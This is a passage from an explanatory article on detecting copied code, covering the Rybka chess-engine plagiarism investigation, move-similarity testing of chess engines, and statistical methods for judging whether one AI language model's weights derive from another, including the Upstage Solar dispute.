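The clearest evidence of copied code concerned another program, Crafty, and earlier versions of Rybka. In 2004 Rajlich entered private versions of Rybka in tournaments run by Olivier Deville, who gave the programs to the ICGA. These versions were numbered 1.4 to 1.6, although they came before 1.0 Beta. In *Pre-Fruit Rybka and Crafty*, Hyatt describes what he, Wegner and Watkins found in version 1.6.1.

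One passage dealt with en passant, a pawn capture that is possible only immediately after an opposing pawn advances two squares. Crafty had once used tables of solved endgames by Steven Edwards that ignored this capture, so Hyatt added a check that stopped Crafty from consulting them when such a capture might arise. From version 16.0, Crafty used tables by Eugene Nalimov that handled the capture correctly, but Hyatt forgot to remove the check. Rybka 1.6.1 contained the same check, which it did not need either.

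Another leftover was a test for the number 99999. A function in Crafty had once returned this value to request a normal evaluation. After Hyatt reorganised the program, the function could never return it, but the test stayed in versions 18.0 to 19.15. Rybka 1.6.1 contained the same test, which could never succeed. Hyatt also reported an almost perfect line-by-line match for a function of about 100 lines that decides whether either side can still win.

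These leftovers are stronger evidence than shared good ideas because an independent programmer would have no reason to write them. The weight of a match depends on the ratio

P(match if copied) / P(match if independent).

One pointless line of code shared by two engines can be stronger evidence of copying than many sensible lines they share. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of copies would keep a bonus for a rook on the seventh rank, and 60 per cent of independent engines would have one anyway. A match is then only 1.5 times as likely with copying as without. Now suppose that only 30 per cent of copies would keep a useless test, but just one independent engine in 10,000 would contain it. A match on that test is 3,000 times as likely with copying as without.

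Some supposed leftovers are less convincing. Crafty's code for clearing a table reset the entry for White's passed pawns twice, apparently instead of resetting White's and Black's once each. Rybka 1.6.1 also cleared one byte twice, but Watkins noted that its table had a different structure and that the match needed more analysis. A leftover can also reach a program through another program. El Chinito, which other programmers identified in 2004 as a Crafty clone, also contained the impossible test, so the test alone would not show which program someone had copied.

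The Crafty evidence supports a finding about the early versions of Rybka and makes Rajlich's general claim of originality harder to believe. It does not prove that the championship versions came from Fruit. Watkins himself found very little internal similarity between the Rybkas of 2004 and 2005, so the case about Fruit needed its own evidence.

Watkins reported fewer leftovers from Fruit in Rybka. Some redundant steps in Fruit's search control reappeared there. Like Fruit, Rybka also compared a time value with a floating-point zero (0.0 rather than 0), although the rest of Rybka's time management used whole numbers. Riis (2012), in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part three)*, replied that Rajlich might have typed a stray dot after the zero, which would have compiled to the same instructions. That slip is plausible, and Watkins had listed the zero among the less important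 points.

### The rating jump

In their *Open letter to the ICGA about the Rybka-Fruit issue*, preserved on the Chessprogramming wiki, the sixteen programmers who asked for an investigation pointed to Rybka's sudden improvement. According to the panel's report, Rybka was rated about 2064 in one of Deville's tournaments and 2919 little more than a year later. On the Elo scale, a player with an 855-point advantage would expect to score over 99 per cent. The report stated that engines normally gain at most 50 to 100 points a year after their first year.

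Levy gave ChessBase ratings of 2793 for Fruit 2.1 and 2885 for the 32-bit version of Rybka 1.0 Beta. He estimated that 64-bit code added about 34 points, which accounts for the 64-bit version's rating of 2919. If all these ratings were comparable, roughly 729 of the 855 points between the old and new Rybka would separate the old Rybka from Fruit, and only 126 would separate Fruit from the new Rybka. An amateur who openly built the engine Toga II on Fruit's code gained 135 points over Fruit. A programmer who started from Fruit could therefore have reached Rybka's level without any extraordinary advance.

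But the ratings come from different lists, and Watkins notes that one list rated Rybka 1.0 Beta at 2773 and another at nearly 2900. Riis argued that new engines often climb quickly and that Rajlich had been able to study earlier releases of Fruit since mid-2004. He also wrote that Rajlich had worked on chess full-time since 2003, but Watkins cites an interview in which Rajlich said he left his job in August or September 2005.

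The jump in Rybka's rating was a good reason to investigate, but either copied code or a rewrite based on published ideas could have caused it. The changes inside Rybka are more informative. Between 2004 and 2005, the way it numbered pieces, stored positions and encoded moves changed from Crafty's pattern to Fruit's. These changes point to a major rewrite modelled on Fruit.

### Riis and Watkins on the reconstructed code

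Riis's most effective criticism concerned a document by Wegner that set Fruit's code for the piece-square tables beside reconstructed code labelled "Rybka". Riis found that the reconstruction included a step that multiplied a value by zero. Any compiler would have removed that step, so nobody could have read it from the compiled program. Rajlich told Levy that the reconstruction was "just someone's imagination", and Hyatt later explained that the easiest way to convince a layperson was to make it "match Fruit as closely as possible".

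Riis also noted that every value in Rybka's tables differed from Fruit's. Even identical values would not have proved that Rybka copied Fruit's code, because many different source programs can produce the same table. The programmer Miguel Ballicora demonstrated this by writing a program that generated both engines' tables but looked nothing like Fruit's code. Rajlich said he had generated his tables with a separate program in another language, C#.

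Watkins replied that Wegner's document had described its code as "simply the functional equivalent", and that the right comparison was how little of Fruit's code had to change to produce Rybka's tables, not the values themselves. He counted 17 or 18 changed numbers and 4 to 6 changed lines out of about 50. No other engine he examined came as close, and nobody answered his challenge to find one that did. He also did not accept the argument about C#, because translating code into another language is still copying.

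Riis is right that the reconstruction cannot show what Rajlich typed, and the heading "Rybka" suggested that it did. Readers who saw two nearly identical columns could not tell how much of the resemblance came from Wegner's choices. Watkins's count avoids this problem because it measures the distance from Fruit's code to Rybka's actual tables and compares it with the distance for other engines. The count still does not prove copying, because piece-square tables follow simple, symmetrical patterns, and someone free to adjust 18 numbers can fit many of them. Watkins described the tables as one of seven items in a partial list.

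Riis also listed ten differences between the two evaluation functions. Watkins accepted at most four: Rybka could cut an evaluation short when the result was already clear, had its own table for unequal exchanges of pieces, judged passed pawns differently, and was tuned differently. These are real contributions, but a program could include them and still have taken some twenty other features from Fruit. Riis's list shows that Rybka was more than a copy, which the ICGA did not dispute.

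The remaining disagreement is about what counts as copying. Riis regarded the choice of evaluation features as an idea that anyone may use. Watkins answered that a detailed selection of features is creative work, like the plot of a novel. The ICGA defined "derived" as direct translation or re-expression of code. Under that definition, the search-control code is especially important, and better evidence than the 7.5 standard deviations, because the investigators reported the same order of steps as well as the same purpose. One reader of Hair's *The Rybka Investigation*, a survey that aimed to be neutral, called such comparisons the strongest part of the case for anyone who trusts the reconstruction.

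### A proposal for automatic comparison

Two years before the verdict, Paolo Ciancarini and Gian Piero Favini proposed a more systematic procedure in *Plagiarism detection in game-playing software* (2009) and a journal version, *Detecting clones in game-playing software* (2009). They wanted an objective framework because tournament directors had to decide case by case how much similarity to allow.

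In the method that Van den Herik and colleagues describe, an organiser runs the source code of two engines through software that universities use to find copied student assignments. Such tools typically ignore names and comments, and look for long runs of matching program structure. The method measures similarity separately in the code for evaluation, search, the rules of chess, and input and output, and gives each part a weight. A human expert then inspects any program that the method flags.

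The weights matter because some parts of an engine are more distinctive than others. Suppose, with invented weights, that the evaluation counts for 50 per cent of the total, the search for 30, and the other two parts for 10 each. A pair of engines with similarities of 10, 20, 90 and 90 per cent in these parts would score 29 per cent overall. A second pair, with similarities of 90, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, would score 53 per cent. A plain average would rank the first pair higher, even though most of what it shares is routine code. Choosing real weights would still require judgement.

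The procedure would make routine checks easier, and van den Herik and colleagues hoped that this would deter copying. But it needs both programs' source code, so it could not have replaced the analysis of Rybka's compiled program. It might also miss code that had been carefully rewritten for a different board representation. Human reviewers check only the programs that the software flags, so they can catch false alarms but not missed copies.

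### What carries over to AI models

When a developer publishes an AI model, an examiner can compare the files released with the weights, much as the ICGA's investigators compared evaluation features. The tokenizer is a good one to start with. It contains a long numbered list of text fragments, which depends on the text its developer used to build it. Two independent developers are very unlikely to produce the same hundred thousand fragments in the same order, so an exact match shows that the tokenizers have a common source.

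A shared tokenizer doesn't show that two models share an origin. Many developers openly reuse published tokenizers, as Naver did for a model whose main language network it trained itself. Configuration files need the same caution because models of similar size often have the same number of layers and the same width. The filtration step should therefore remove these values as common knowledge. An unusual combination of settings is more informative if the examiner has checked how often it occurs among unrelated models.

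Leftovers can also help identify a model's source. A text-only model might have vocabulary entries reserved for images, or a default instruction that gives it another company's name. In the 2026 dispute over the coding model Composer 2, a forgotten model identifier revealed a source. But a leftover proves the origin only of the file or passage that contains it, because a developer may have copied a configuration file and then trained new weights.

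A lack of obvious traces of copying does not clear a developer. Riis pointed out that Rybka lacked about 18 of Fruit's 20 user settings, and Watkins answered that a competent programmer could remove them in 15 minutes. Renaming a model or editing its configuration file can be just as quick.

Shared program code is even weaker evidence that one model's weights derive from another's, because many unrelated models run on the same open-source software. A shared architecture does not prove derivation either, as Thakur and Khoury showed by comparing Llama 2 with independently trained models of the same design.

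## Comparing the moves two engines choose

Comparing the moves two engines choose takes far less work than reconstructing their logic from machine code. An examiner gives both engines the same positions and counts how often they choose the same move. Don Dailey, who helped write the engine Komodo, released a tool for this in 2010, when the chess community was arguing over engines derived from Fruit and Rybka 3.

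### How Dailey's tester works

Dailey described the first version in the forum thread *Similarity Detector Available*. The test has four steps:

1. Take a fixed set of positions from random games. The first version had 2,000.
2. Give the engine the same short time for each position, for example 100 milliseconds, then order it to stop.
3. Record the move it chose.
4. For each pair of engines, divide the number of matching moves by the number of positions.

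Dailey's sample run compared RobboLito, an open-source engine, with ten others. RobboLito chose the same move as Houdini 1.5 in 1,385 of 2,000 positions (69.25 per cent), the highest match rate of the ten. The rate was second highest with Rybka 3, at 66.90 per cent, and lowest with Fruit 2.1, at 56.20 per cent.

Similar scores in this list do not show that two engines resemble each other. One reader drew that conclusion about Komodo and Stockfish, which both scored around 60 per cent. Miguel Ballicora showed the mistake with a small example in which two engines each agree with a third on 70 per cent of positions but agree with each other on only 40 per cent.

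Each test position should offer several reasonable moves, because any two competent engines will agree when one move is plainly best. Ed Schröder reports on his website, rebel13.nl, that when he later tried 1,500 positions from a well-known test of playing strength, the similarities were alarmingly high because the positions were too easy. The level of similarity that counts as suspicious therefore has to be worked out separately for each set of positions.

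Dailey's third version, SIM03, had 8,238 positions and became the standard tool.

### How often unrelated engines agree

With that many positions, luck in choosing them hardly matters. If two engines agree at a true rate p, the standard error over N positions is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

For p = 0.5 and N = 8,238, the standard error is √(0.25/8,238) ≈ 0.0055, or 0.55 percentage points. The measured figure will fall within about 1.1 points of the true rate 19 times out of 20. With 2,000 positions the standard error would be twice as large, but still small compared with the difference between 50 and 65 per cent.

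It is hard to establish a baseline for how often strong engines choose the same move when nobody has copied anything. Testing a language model by its answers requires the same kind of baseline. *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections* (Hair, 2011) used Dailey's tool to compare all 666 pairs among 37 engines that were not highly similar. Hair gave the strongest engine, Houdini 1.5, 10 milliseconds per position and doubled the time for every 100 Elo points by which another engine was weaker, so Fruit 2.1 got 381 milliseconds.

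Pairs of engines agreed on 45.71 per cent of positions on average. The standard deviation was 2.31 points, four times the sampling error, so most of the spread came from real differences between pairs. Three pairs were more than three standard deviations above the average, compared with about one expected under a normal distribution. Aristarch and List agreed most often, on 54.82 per cent of positions.

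Hair then added engines that he had left out of the baseline, and some pairs were far outside this range:

| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Houdini 1.00 and RobboLito | 71.15% |
| Loop 2007 and Fruit 2.1 | 71.13% |
| Onno 1.0.4 and Fruit 2.1 | 67.83% |
| Rybka 1.0 Beta and Strelka 2.0 | 66.78% |
| Rybka 3 and RobboLito | 59.16% |
| Rybka 1.0 Beta and Fruit 2.1 | 56.85% |

Most of the outliers belonged to a family around Fruit or to one around Rybka 3 and RobboLito. Schröder says the second family arose because someone disassembled Rybka 3 in 2009 and turned it into readable source code, from which RobboLito and many other engines came.

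Game records supported the result for Loop. During its opponent's turn, an engine often analyses the reply it predicts, and testers record how often the prediction is correct. A forum member pointed out that Loop and Fruit 2.2.1 had predicted each other's moves about 76 per cent of the time, the highest rate for any two engines from different families.

Similar strength does not explain the outliers. Later in the same discussion, Hair plotted a larger set of 3,403 pairs, in which agreement fell only slightly as the gap in strength grew. Philou and Stockfish agreed on more than 60 per cent of moves although they were about 550 Elo points apart.

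### Rybka, Fruit and Onno

Rybka 1.0 Beta chose the same moves as Fruit less often than might be expected, given Watkins's finding that their evaluation functions shared about 74 per cent of their features. Their agreement was 4.68 standard deviations above the average, but eight other entries in Hair's list, including a later Rybka, agreed with Fruit more often. One likely reason the agreement was not higher is that Rajlich had tuned the numbers attached to the shared features, and an engine with different numbers will often prefer different moves.

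Two experienced analysts drew opposite conclusions from these data. Ballicora grouped the engines into a family tree and saw no unreasonable similarity between Rybka and Fruit. Watkins refined Hair's method and called the matching "abnormally large". Hair, in *Adam Hair's article on Pairwise comparison of engines*, thought the data showed only that Fruit had influenced Rybka.

Onno Garms, who wrote the engine Onno, challenged the baseline, objecting that Hair's choice of "original" engines was subjective and that the 666 pairs were not independent of each other. Hair conceded that he had left out engines very similar to Fruit because including them would have hidden the link between Rybka and Fruit. If any of those engines was original, he had removed evidence that high agreement can arise without copying. This is a good reason not to convert 4.68 standard deviations into a probability, and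 Hair did not claim the usual statistical significance for his results.

Onno may be such an engine. Garms said that studying Fruit's source code had led him to chess programming and that many of his algorithms resembled Fruit's. He also said that he had written Onno from scratch and used none of Fruit's code. Onno nevertheless agreed with Fruit on 67.83 per cent of positions. In his own 2008 test, Garms found that Onno was even closer to Loop, whose source code he had never seen. If his account is right, an engine can agree with another as often as a suspected clone does because its programmer reimplemented published algorithms, which copyright law allows.

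Two engines may also choose the same moves because their programmers tuned them automatically or trained them on the same data. The Chessprogramming wiki lists tuning and training, along with shared ideas and copied code, as possible causes of a high similarity score.

### The 60 and 65 per cent lines

Programmers and testers debated where to set the usual warning levels. Schröder recalled in the forum thread *SIMEX 2.1* (2019) that some wanted to treat an engine as suspect from 55 per cent and others from 65, and that most settled on 60. Whittington called the 60 per cent threshold "a political line". Simex, Schröder's successor to SIM03, marks scores of 60 to 64 per cent in yellow or orange and scores from 65 per cent in red. The wiki also describes scores above 65 per cent in SIM03 as high.

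Whittington compared versions of Stockfish with each other to interpret the agreement scores. He assumed one release a year and limited every engine to a search one move deep. Versions a year apart agreed on 73.69 per cent of moves, versions two years apart on 64.24, and versions five years apart on 49.95. A score of 65 per cent therefore corresponds to roughly two years of Stockfish development.

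These figures also show that the test would miss many real descendants. Each of those versions derives from the one before, yet after three years the average agreement is below 60 per cent. Fruit 2.3 agreed with Fruit 2.1 on only 59.29 per cent of moves. Schröder accepted that a low score never rules out derivation.

He also wrote that no false positive had been found in ten years. That is hard to verify because someone would have to examine the code of every engine that scored above the line. If Garms is right, Onno would count as a false positive for copied code. An early user of Dailey's tool, posting as IWB, reported 65 per cent agreement between engines that could have nothing in common, but did not name them in his post.

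The percentage of matching moves depends heavily on how the tester ran the engines. RobboLito and Rybka 3 scored 66.90 per cent in Dailey's sample run but 59.16 in Hair's, with slightly different versions of RobboLito, so the pair would be marked red in the first and unmarked in the second. While developing Simex, Schröder posted a 2019 run at 100 milliseconds in *Similarity tester*. Stockfish 10 agreed with Brainfish, a modified Stockfish, on about 62 per cent of moves in that run, which is below the threshold for red even though the two engines are closely related.

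| How the tester limited the engines | Unrelated engines | Known relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Time adjusted for strength (Hair) | 45.7% on average | Strelka 2.0 and Rybka 1.0 Beta, 66.8% |
| 100 milliseconds (Schröder) | About 44 to 53% | Stockfish 10 and Brainfish, 62.4% |
| One move deep (Whittington) | About 30 to 40% | Stockfish versions two years apart, 64.2% |

Hair warned in the forum thread *Similarity tests* that a 60 per cent match between one pair of engines is "meaningless" without results for other pairs. A tester should also run each engine twice, because a fast search does not always end on the same move. An engine whose moves often change between runs cannot closely match its own clone.

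### What happens with more time, or almost none

Engines choose the same move more often when they have more time. Schröder ran the same positions at five time limits, from 100 milliseconds to 2.5 seconds, and similarity rose as the limit increased. At 2.5 seconds, Ethereal 11.25's similarity to each of three other engines slightly exceeded the 60 per cent threshold. An engine that searches deeper is more likely to find the objectively best move, regardless of its evaluation function, so the test becomes worse at telling engines apart.

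Some engines don't keep to their time limit either. Rybka 1.0 should have needed 824 seconds for 8,238 positions at 100 milliseconds each, but under Simex it took 3,670. Watkins had avoided this problem in *Some experimental "similarity" data* by stopping every engine at a fixed depth.

In August 2019 Schröder went further and set the depth to one. At that depth an engine looks only at the positions right after its own possible moves, so its choice depends mostly on its evaluation function. He acknowledged later in the same thread that this was imperfect, because many engines still follow captures and checks beyond the nominal depth, in different ways. Rybka 1.0 also misreported its depth by two, so a setting of one really meant three. After a patch corrected this, its similarity to Fruit was "sky-high".

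Other engines, such as Booot and Laser, ignored the depth limit altogether. Schröder wrote in an earlier part of *SIMEX 2.1* that he noticed this too late. The next day, Whittington used Booot's low scores as an example of how an independent engine behaves. The published results, in rebel13.nl's *Similarity Report 2019*, used Hiarcs, Arasan and ProDeo as the examples instead, and put independent engines at 35 to 40 per cent.

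That report covered 135 engines, and its most interesting results are sudden changes between versions of the same engine. It found that Shredder's similarity to Stockfish rose from 45.49 to 65.12 per cent between versions 12 and 13, while its rating rose by 325 Elo points. Houdini gained 180 Elo points from version 4 to 5, and its similarity to Stockfish 7 rose from 40.14 to 61.65 per cent. TCEC later disqualified Houdini for containing copied code. Such a jump is better evidence of derivation than a high score alone, because the earlier version serves as a control. Gradual convergence among strong engines would not produce a change of about 20 percentage points in one release, although tuning an engine on Stockfish's scores might.

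Other evidence, such as release dates, is needed to show which engine borrowed from the other. The report also lists a jump in Komodo's similarity to Houdini 5 when Komodo 9 appeared. Houdini 5 came out in 2016, more than a year after Komodo 9, so if either programmer borrowed from the other, it was more likely Houdini's programmer.

The two kinds of test gave different results for Crafty. At depth one, its similarity to Fruit 2.1 rose from 43.51 per cent in version 20.13 to 57.00 per cent in version 23.3. In Hair's test, which included version 23.4 as one of 37 controls, Crafty's agreement with Fruit must have been below about 53 per cent, because it was not among the three outliers. The depth-one score alone would have raised some suspicion that Crafty had borrowed from Fruit.

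### The retest and the supposed bug

Nobody involved in the 2019 work knew how Dailey had chosen his 8,238 positions. Whittington found that many came from early in the game, with all the pieces still on the board. In *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum*, Whittington and Schröder (2019) therefore repeated the depth-one test with 160,000 positions. They started from a pool of a billion positions from human and computer games, kept the 1,000 most common combinations of pieces, and drew 40,000 positions for each of four phases from opening to endgame.

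The main patterns also appeared in the retest. Crafty moved closer to Fruit at version 22.2, and Komodo moved about 15 points closer to Stockfish with versions 9 and 10. Fire 7.1 agreed with Stockfish 7 on between 70 and nearly 90 per cent of moves, depending on the phase. Dailey's selection of positions is therefore unlikely to have caused the earlier results, but the retest could not correct for differences in how engines handle a search depth of one.

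A bug report from 2019 deserves little weight because it was probably an April Fools' joke. In *SIM new version*, Schröder (2019) announced that SIM03 sometimes recorded the wrong move and that he had fixed the bug. He wrote that, after the fix, Xiphos reached 64 per cent similarity with Stockfish and Komodo reached 61 per cent, while old Rybka 3 derivatives no longer stood out. If true, this would have undermined years of accusations. But he posted it on 1 April, and one reply asked about the date. Another user ran the new version and found only 52.88 per cent agreement between Xiphos and Stockfish. In September, Schröder himself stated that the tool had produced no false positives.

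### Engines with neural networks

Neural networks again changed the baseline rate of agreement. Kappe reported in the *SIMEX 2.1* discussion that one network trained on human games and Stockfish data agreed with most Leela networks on 55 to 60 per cent of moves, and that agreement above 60 per cent was common among the Leela networks. Stockfish agreed with them on 40 to 50 per cent. A threshold set for older engines would therefore flag many of these networks, whether or not one derived from another.

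The same threshold is too high for Stockfish and its relatives. In *sim03*, FireFather ran Dailey's tool on engines up to Stockfish 15, and no pair reached 65 per cent. Stockfish 15 and its immediate predecessor chose the same move in 64.31 per cent of positions. The highest score, 64.70 per cent, was between Stockfish 14.1 and ShashChess, which is built on Stockfish's code.

Tournament games are a poor substitute for a controlled test. One participant in Birchfield's thread *Maia Chess, Engine Similarity, and Detecting Clones* said that Leela and Stockfish choose the same move 75 to 80 per cent of the time or more in TCEC games. The long thinking times in TCEC and the many forced moves in real games both raise agreement.

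Schröder's rebel13.nl eventually concluded that comparing moves does not work for engines with the small networks that Stockfish introduced, and turned to comparing the scores that engines give to positions. If aᵢ and bᵢ are two engines' scores for position i, the root-mean-square difference is

√(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²/N).

A small difference in scores means the engines judge positions alike. Scores hold more information than moves, since two engines can prefer the same move while disagreeing about how good it is. But a programmer who doubled every score would greatly increase the difference without changing any moves. Ballicora avoided this problem in earlier work with Hair by comparing only how the engines ranked the positions.

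### A reason to investigate

Hair described his results as "no proof of anything", only circumstantial patterns that needed further information. In *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections Revisited* (2012), he suggested using the tool with other tests to filter for possible clones. Schröder replied that tournament directors should test entrants before an event to save a lot of trouble afterwards. He would have let each director decide what percentage of matching moves was acceptable. The ICGA's removal of Lion++ after four rounds is the kind of disruption Schröder wanted to prevent.

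The threshold would need to be high, because a director who compared ten entrants with 37 reference engines would make 370 comparisons. In Hair's baseline, three of 666 pairs were more than three standard deviations above the average, a limit of about 53 per cent. At that rate, a director who used the same limit would get one or two false alarms. None of Hair's baseline pairs reached 60 per cent, but he had chosen the engines partly for their low similarity.

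This is reasonable as a first filter, provided that a high score leads to an inspection of the code and not straight to exclusion. Garms opposed any use of Hair's measure as a standard of originality. He feared that it would protect algorithms that anyone may lawfully use, and that the strongest engines would stay out of ICGA events. Sven Schüle, another participant in the 2011 discussion, noted that a rule of one engine per family would also exclude Toga, which had followed Fruit's licence. Graham Banks, who tested engines for a rating list, had been reluctant to test some suspected derivatives. Hair's figures made borrowing from open-source engines look so widespread that he no longer thought it fair to single out one or two.

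## Comparing weights

An examiner who has both models' weights can compare them directly instead of relying on the models' answers. It is hard to reduce billions of numbers to a single figure and to know what that figure would be for two models with no common origin. In January 2026 a South Korean company had to defend itself publicly because its accuser had calculated such a figure without first checking it against unrelated models.

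### Distance and angle

The simplest method treats the corresponding weights of two models as two long lists, a and b. The usual measures are the distance between the lists and the cosine of the angle between them:

distance = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

cosine similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²).

Most of a model's tables contain positive and negative weights that average close to zero. If two such tables are unrelated, the products aᵢbᵢ largely cancel out and the cosine is close to 0. The cosine between a table and its lightly fine-tuned copy stays close to 1, so a figure like the 99.5 per cent for Naver's encoder can be informative.

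Distance is harder to interpret because it has no fixed scale. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that Xu and colleagues had found some related models further apart than some unrelated ones. Both measures also require tables of the same size, with their units in the same order.

### The accusation against Upstage

Upstage, a start-up, was one of the five teams in the South Korean programme that later dropped Naver Cloud. It presented its model Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025. Two days later Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was that some of the two models' LayerNorm weights were 96.8 per cent similar. The programme required teams to train their models from scratch,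 so the claim threatened Upstage's place in it.

LayerNorm is a step that keeps the numbers inside a model at a manageable size. It brings each incoming list of numbers to a standard scale, then multiplies each entry by its own LayerNorm weight.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered on 2 January before about 70 people from industry and government and some 2,000 online viewers. Digital Today reported that he disclosed training logs and checkpoints (weights saved during training). In such records, a model trained from random weights makes useless predictions at first and gradually improves, whereas one initialized with GLM's weights would normally predict much better from the start.

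Kim also pointed out, correctly, that LayerNorm weights make up only about 0.0004 per cent of Solar (48 layers with two lists of 4,096 weights each have about 393,000 weights, out of 100 billion). He added that the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different from other models, but that does not follow from the size of the part Ko had compared. He also said that Solar's tokenizer had 196,000 entries and shared only about 80,000 of them, or 41 per cent, with GLM's 150,000. This makes it unlikely that Upstage reused GLM's tokenizer unchanged, but it is weak evidence about the weights.

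His best argument was that the cosine similarity of LayerNorm weights is high for any two language models. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Upstage had repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation, which subtracts the average first, and found no match. Kevin Ko, a researcher at the internet company Kakao, also concluded that Solar did not derive from GLM.

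By then the original report was no longer online. In a later post, its author accepted that the two models' token embeddings would naturally be similar because their architecture and training code were similar, but accused Upstage of using most of GLM's training code without credit. Kim replied that nobody outside Zhipu could have done so, because large developers do not publish their training code. On 3 January the head of Sionic AI apologised, saying the project's national importance had seemed to justify going public before further checks. The dispute had lasted three days. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, wrote that the dispute left open how to manage scrutiny of national AI projects.

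### Why 96.8 per cent meant so little

LayerNorm weights are unusual because nearly all of them are positive. Developers typically set them to 1 before training, and they remain mostly positive afterwards. Take two independent lists of n such weights, each with mean m and standard deviation s. The deviations from the mean are unrelated, so they roughly cancel out in the sum of products, which leaves

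Σaᵢbᵢ ≈ nm².

The length of each list is about √(n(m² + s²)), so

cosine similarity ≈ m² / (m² + s²).

With m = 1 and s = 0.18, this gives 1/1.0324, or about 0.97, although the two lists are unrelated. With s = 0.1, it gives 0.99.

The solution is to subtract each list's mean before calculating the cosine, which gives the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (√Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · √Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²).

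For two independent lists of 4,096 numbers, r will usually be within about 0.03 of zero.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction and added two comparisons that the first report had lacked. These were with INTELLECT-3, which another developer had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent model by Microsoft.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
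|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and Phi | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | 0.99 | 0.02 |

On the original measure, Solar was more similar to Microsoft's model than to GLM, the model Upstage had supposedly copied. Testing a single control model or comparing layers in different positions would have revealed the problem before anyone made an accusation. The average cosine between Solar and GLM was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions, so the measure barely distinguished matching layers from others.

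The revised document's text describes correlations between −0.05 and +0.05 from layer to layer, which is not entirely consistent with the standard deviation of only 0.005 given in an appendix. Either way, the values are far from those of the known fine-tune. But LayerNorm weights are only a small part of a model, so Sionic AI was right not to treat these values as proof that Solar was independent. Upstage's training records were better evidence of that.

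### Products of weight tables

Subtracting the mean does not help if two models store the same units in different orders. Comparing products of tables can. In the simplest form of attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, the model scores pairs of tokens with the product of two tables, W_Q W_Kᵀ. If someone reorders the units inside this step with a permutation matrix P, the tables become W_Q P and W_K P. Their product is

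(W_Q P)(W_K P)ᵀ = W_Q P Pᵀ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

because PPᵀ is the identity matrix. Both tables look different after the change, but the product is the same.

HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on this property. According to Zhu and colleagues, it calculates the cosine similarity between products of certain weight tables in the two models. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) tested HuRef on LeaFBench, a benchmark for methods of this kind, and it reached 99.2 per cent accuracy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it found 94.3 per cent of the related ones. Its main limitation is that the two models must have the same depth and width.

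### Internal activations

An examiner can also run both models on the same texts and compare their activations, the numbers that pass between layers. REEF, a method from 2025, does this with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold one model's activations, with a row for each text and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the other's. After subtracting the mean of every column, the examiner calculates

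CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is high if the two models treat the same texts as similar to each other. The order of the units does not affect it, and the models can have different widths.

REEF is therefore more widely applicable than HuRef, but it was less accurate in both available comparisons. On LeaFBench its accuracy was 89.2 per cent, and it found only 63.4 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent false positive rate. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an adapted version of HuRef separated all 15 related pairs from all 14 unrelated ones, while REEF could find only 12 of the 15 without a false positive. One likely reason for REEF's lower accuracy is that independent models trained on similar text learn to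 group the same texts together.

### Spectral fingerprints

Two methods from 2026 use the singular values of weight tables. A weight table stretches its input by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are these amounts. Reordering or rotating the units doesn't change the singular values.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, reduce each table W to one number,

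t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

They list this number for every layer and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two models' lists. They do this separately for seven kinds of table and average the correlations. If the models have different numbers of layers, they first stretch the shorter list by interpolation.

Chen and colleagues tested more than 110 pairs in three groups: independent models, models of different sizes from the same series, and models with a common base. Pairs with a common base scored close to 1. Pairs from the same series scored lower, but clearly higher than independent ones. Chen and colleagues count the higher same-series scores as a success because they want to detect any kind of relationship, but these scores are a drawback for an examiner who only wants to know whether a developer reused weights. Two sizes of Qwen have the same maker and a similar training process,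 but one need not have started from the other's weights. A rival's model trained with the same published recipe might also get a raised score.

The method of He and colleagues measures how evenly the stretching is spread across directions. It uses the "gate" table, which controls how much each unit in a layer contributes. The examiner divides each of the largest singular values by their sum to get shares qᵢ, then calculates

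f = exp(−Σqᵢ log qᵢ).

The value of f is close to 1 when one direction dominates and equals k when k directions contribute equally. The examiner averages f within each of eight successive groups of layers, then takes the squared correlation between the two models' eight averages.

On the 29 pairs, every related pair scored at least 0.91 and none of the 14 unrelated pairs scored above 0.23. But on a larger set of 120 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 found 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of 90 unrelated ones, or 4.4 per cent. If the eight numbers varied independently, a score above 0.9 would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 comparisons. The false matches probably occur because the numbers change gradually from the first layers to the last, and some unrelated models have similar trends.

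### Pangu and Qwen

The same weakness affects the claim in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, July 2025) that Huawei made its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the sub-networks in a layer, whereas Qwen2.5-14B is a "dense" model. Yoon and colleagues suspected upcycling, which is copying a dense model's weights into a mixture-of-experts model and then training it further.

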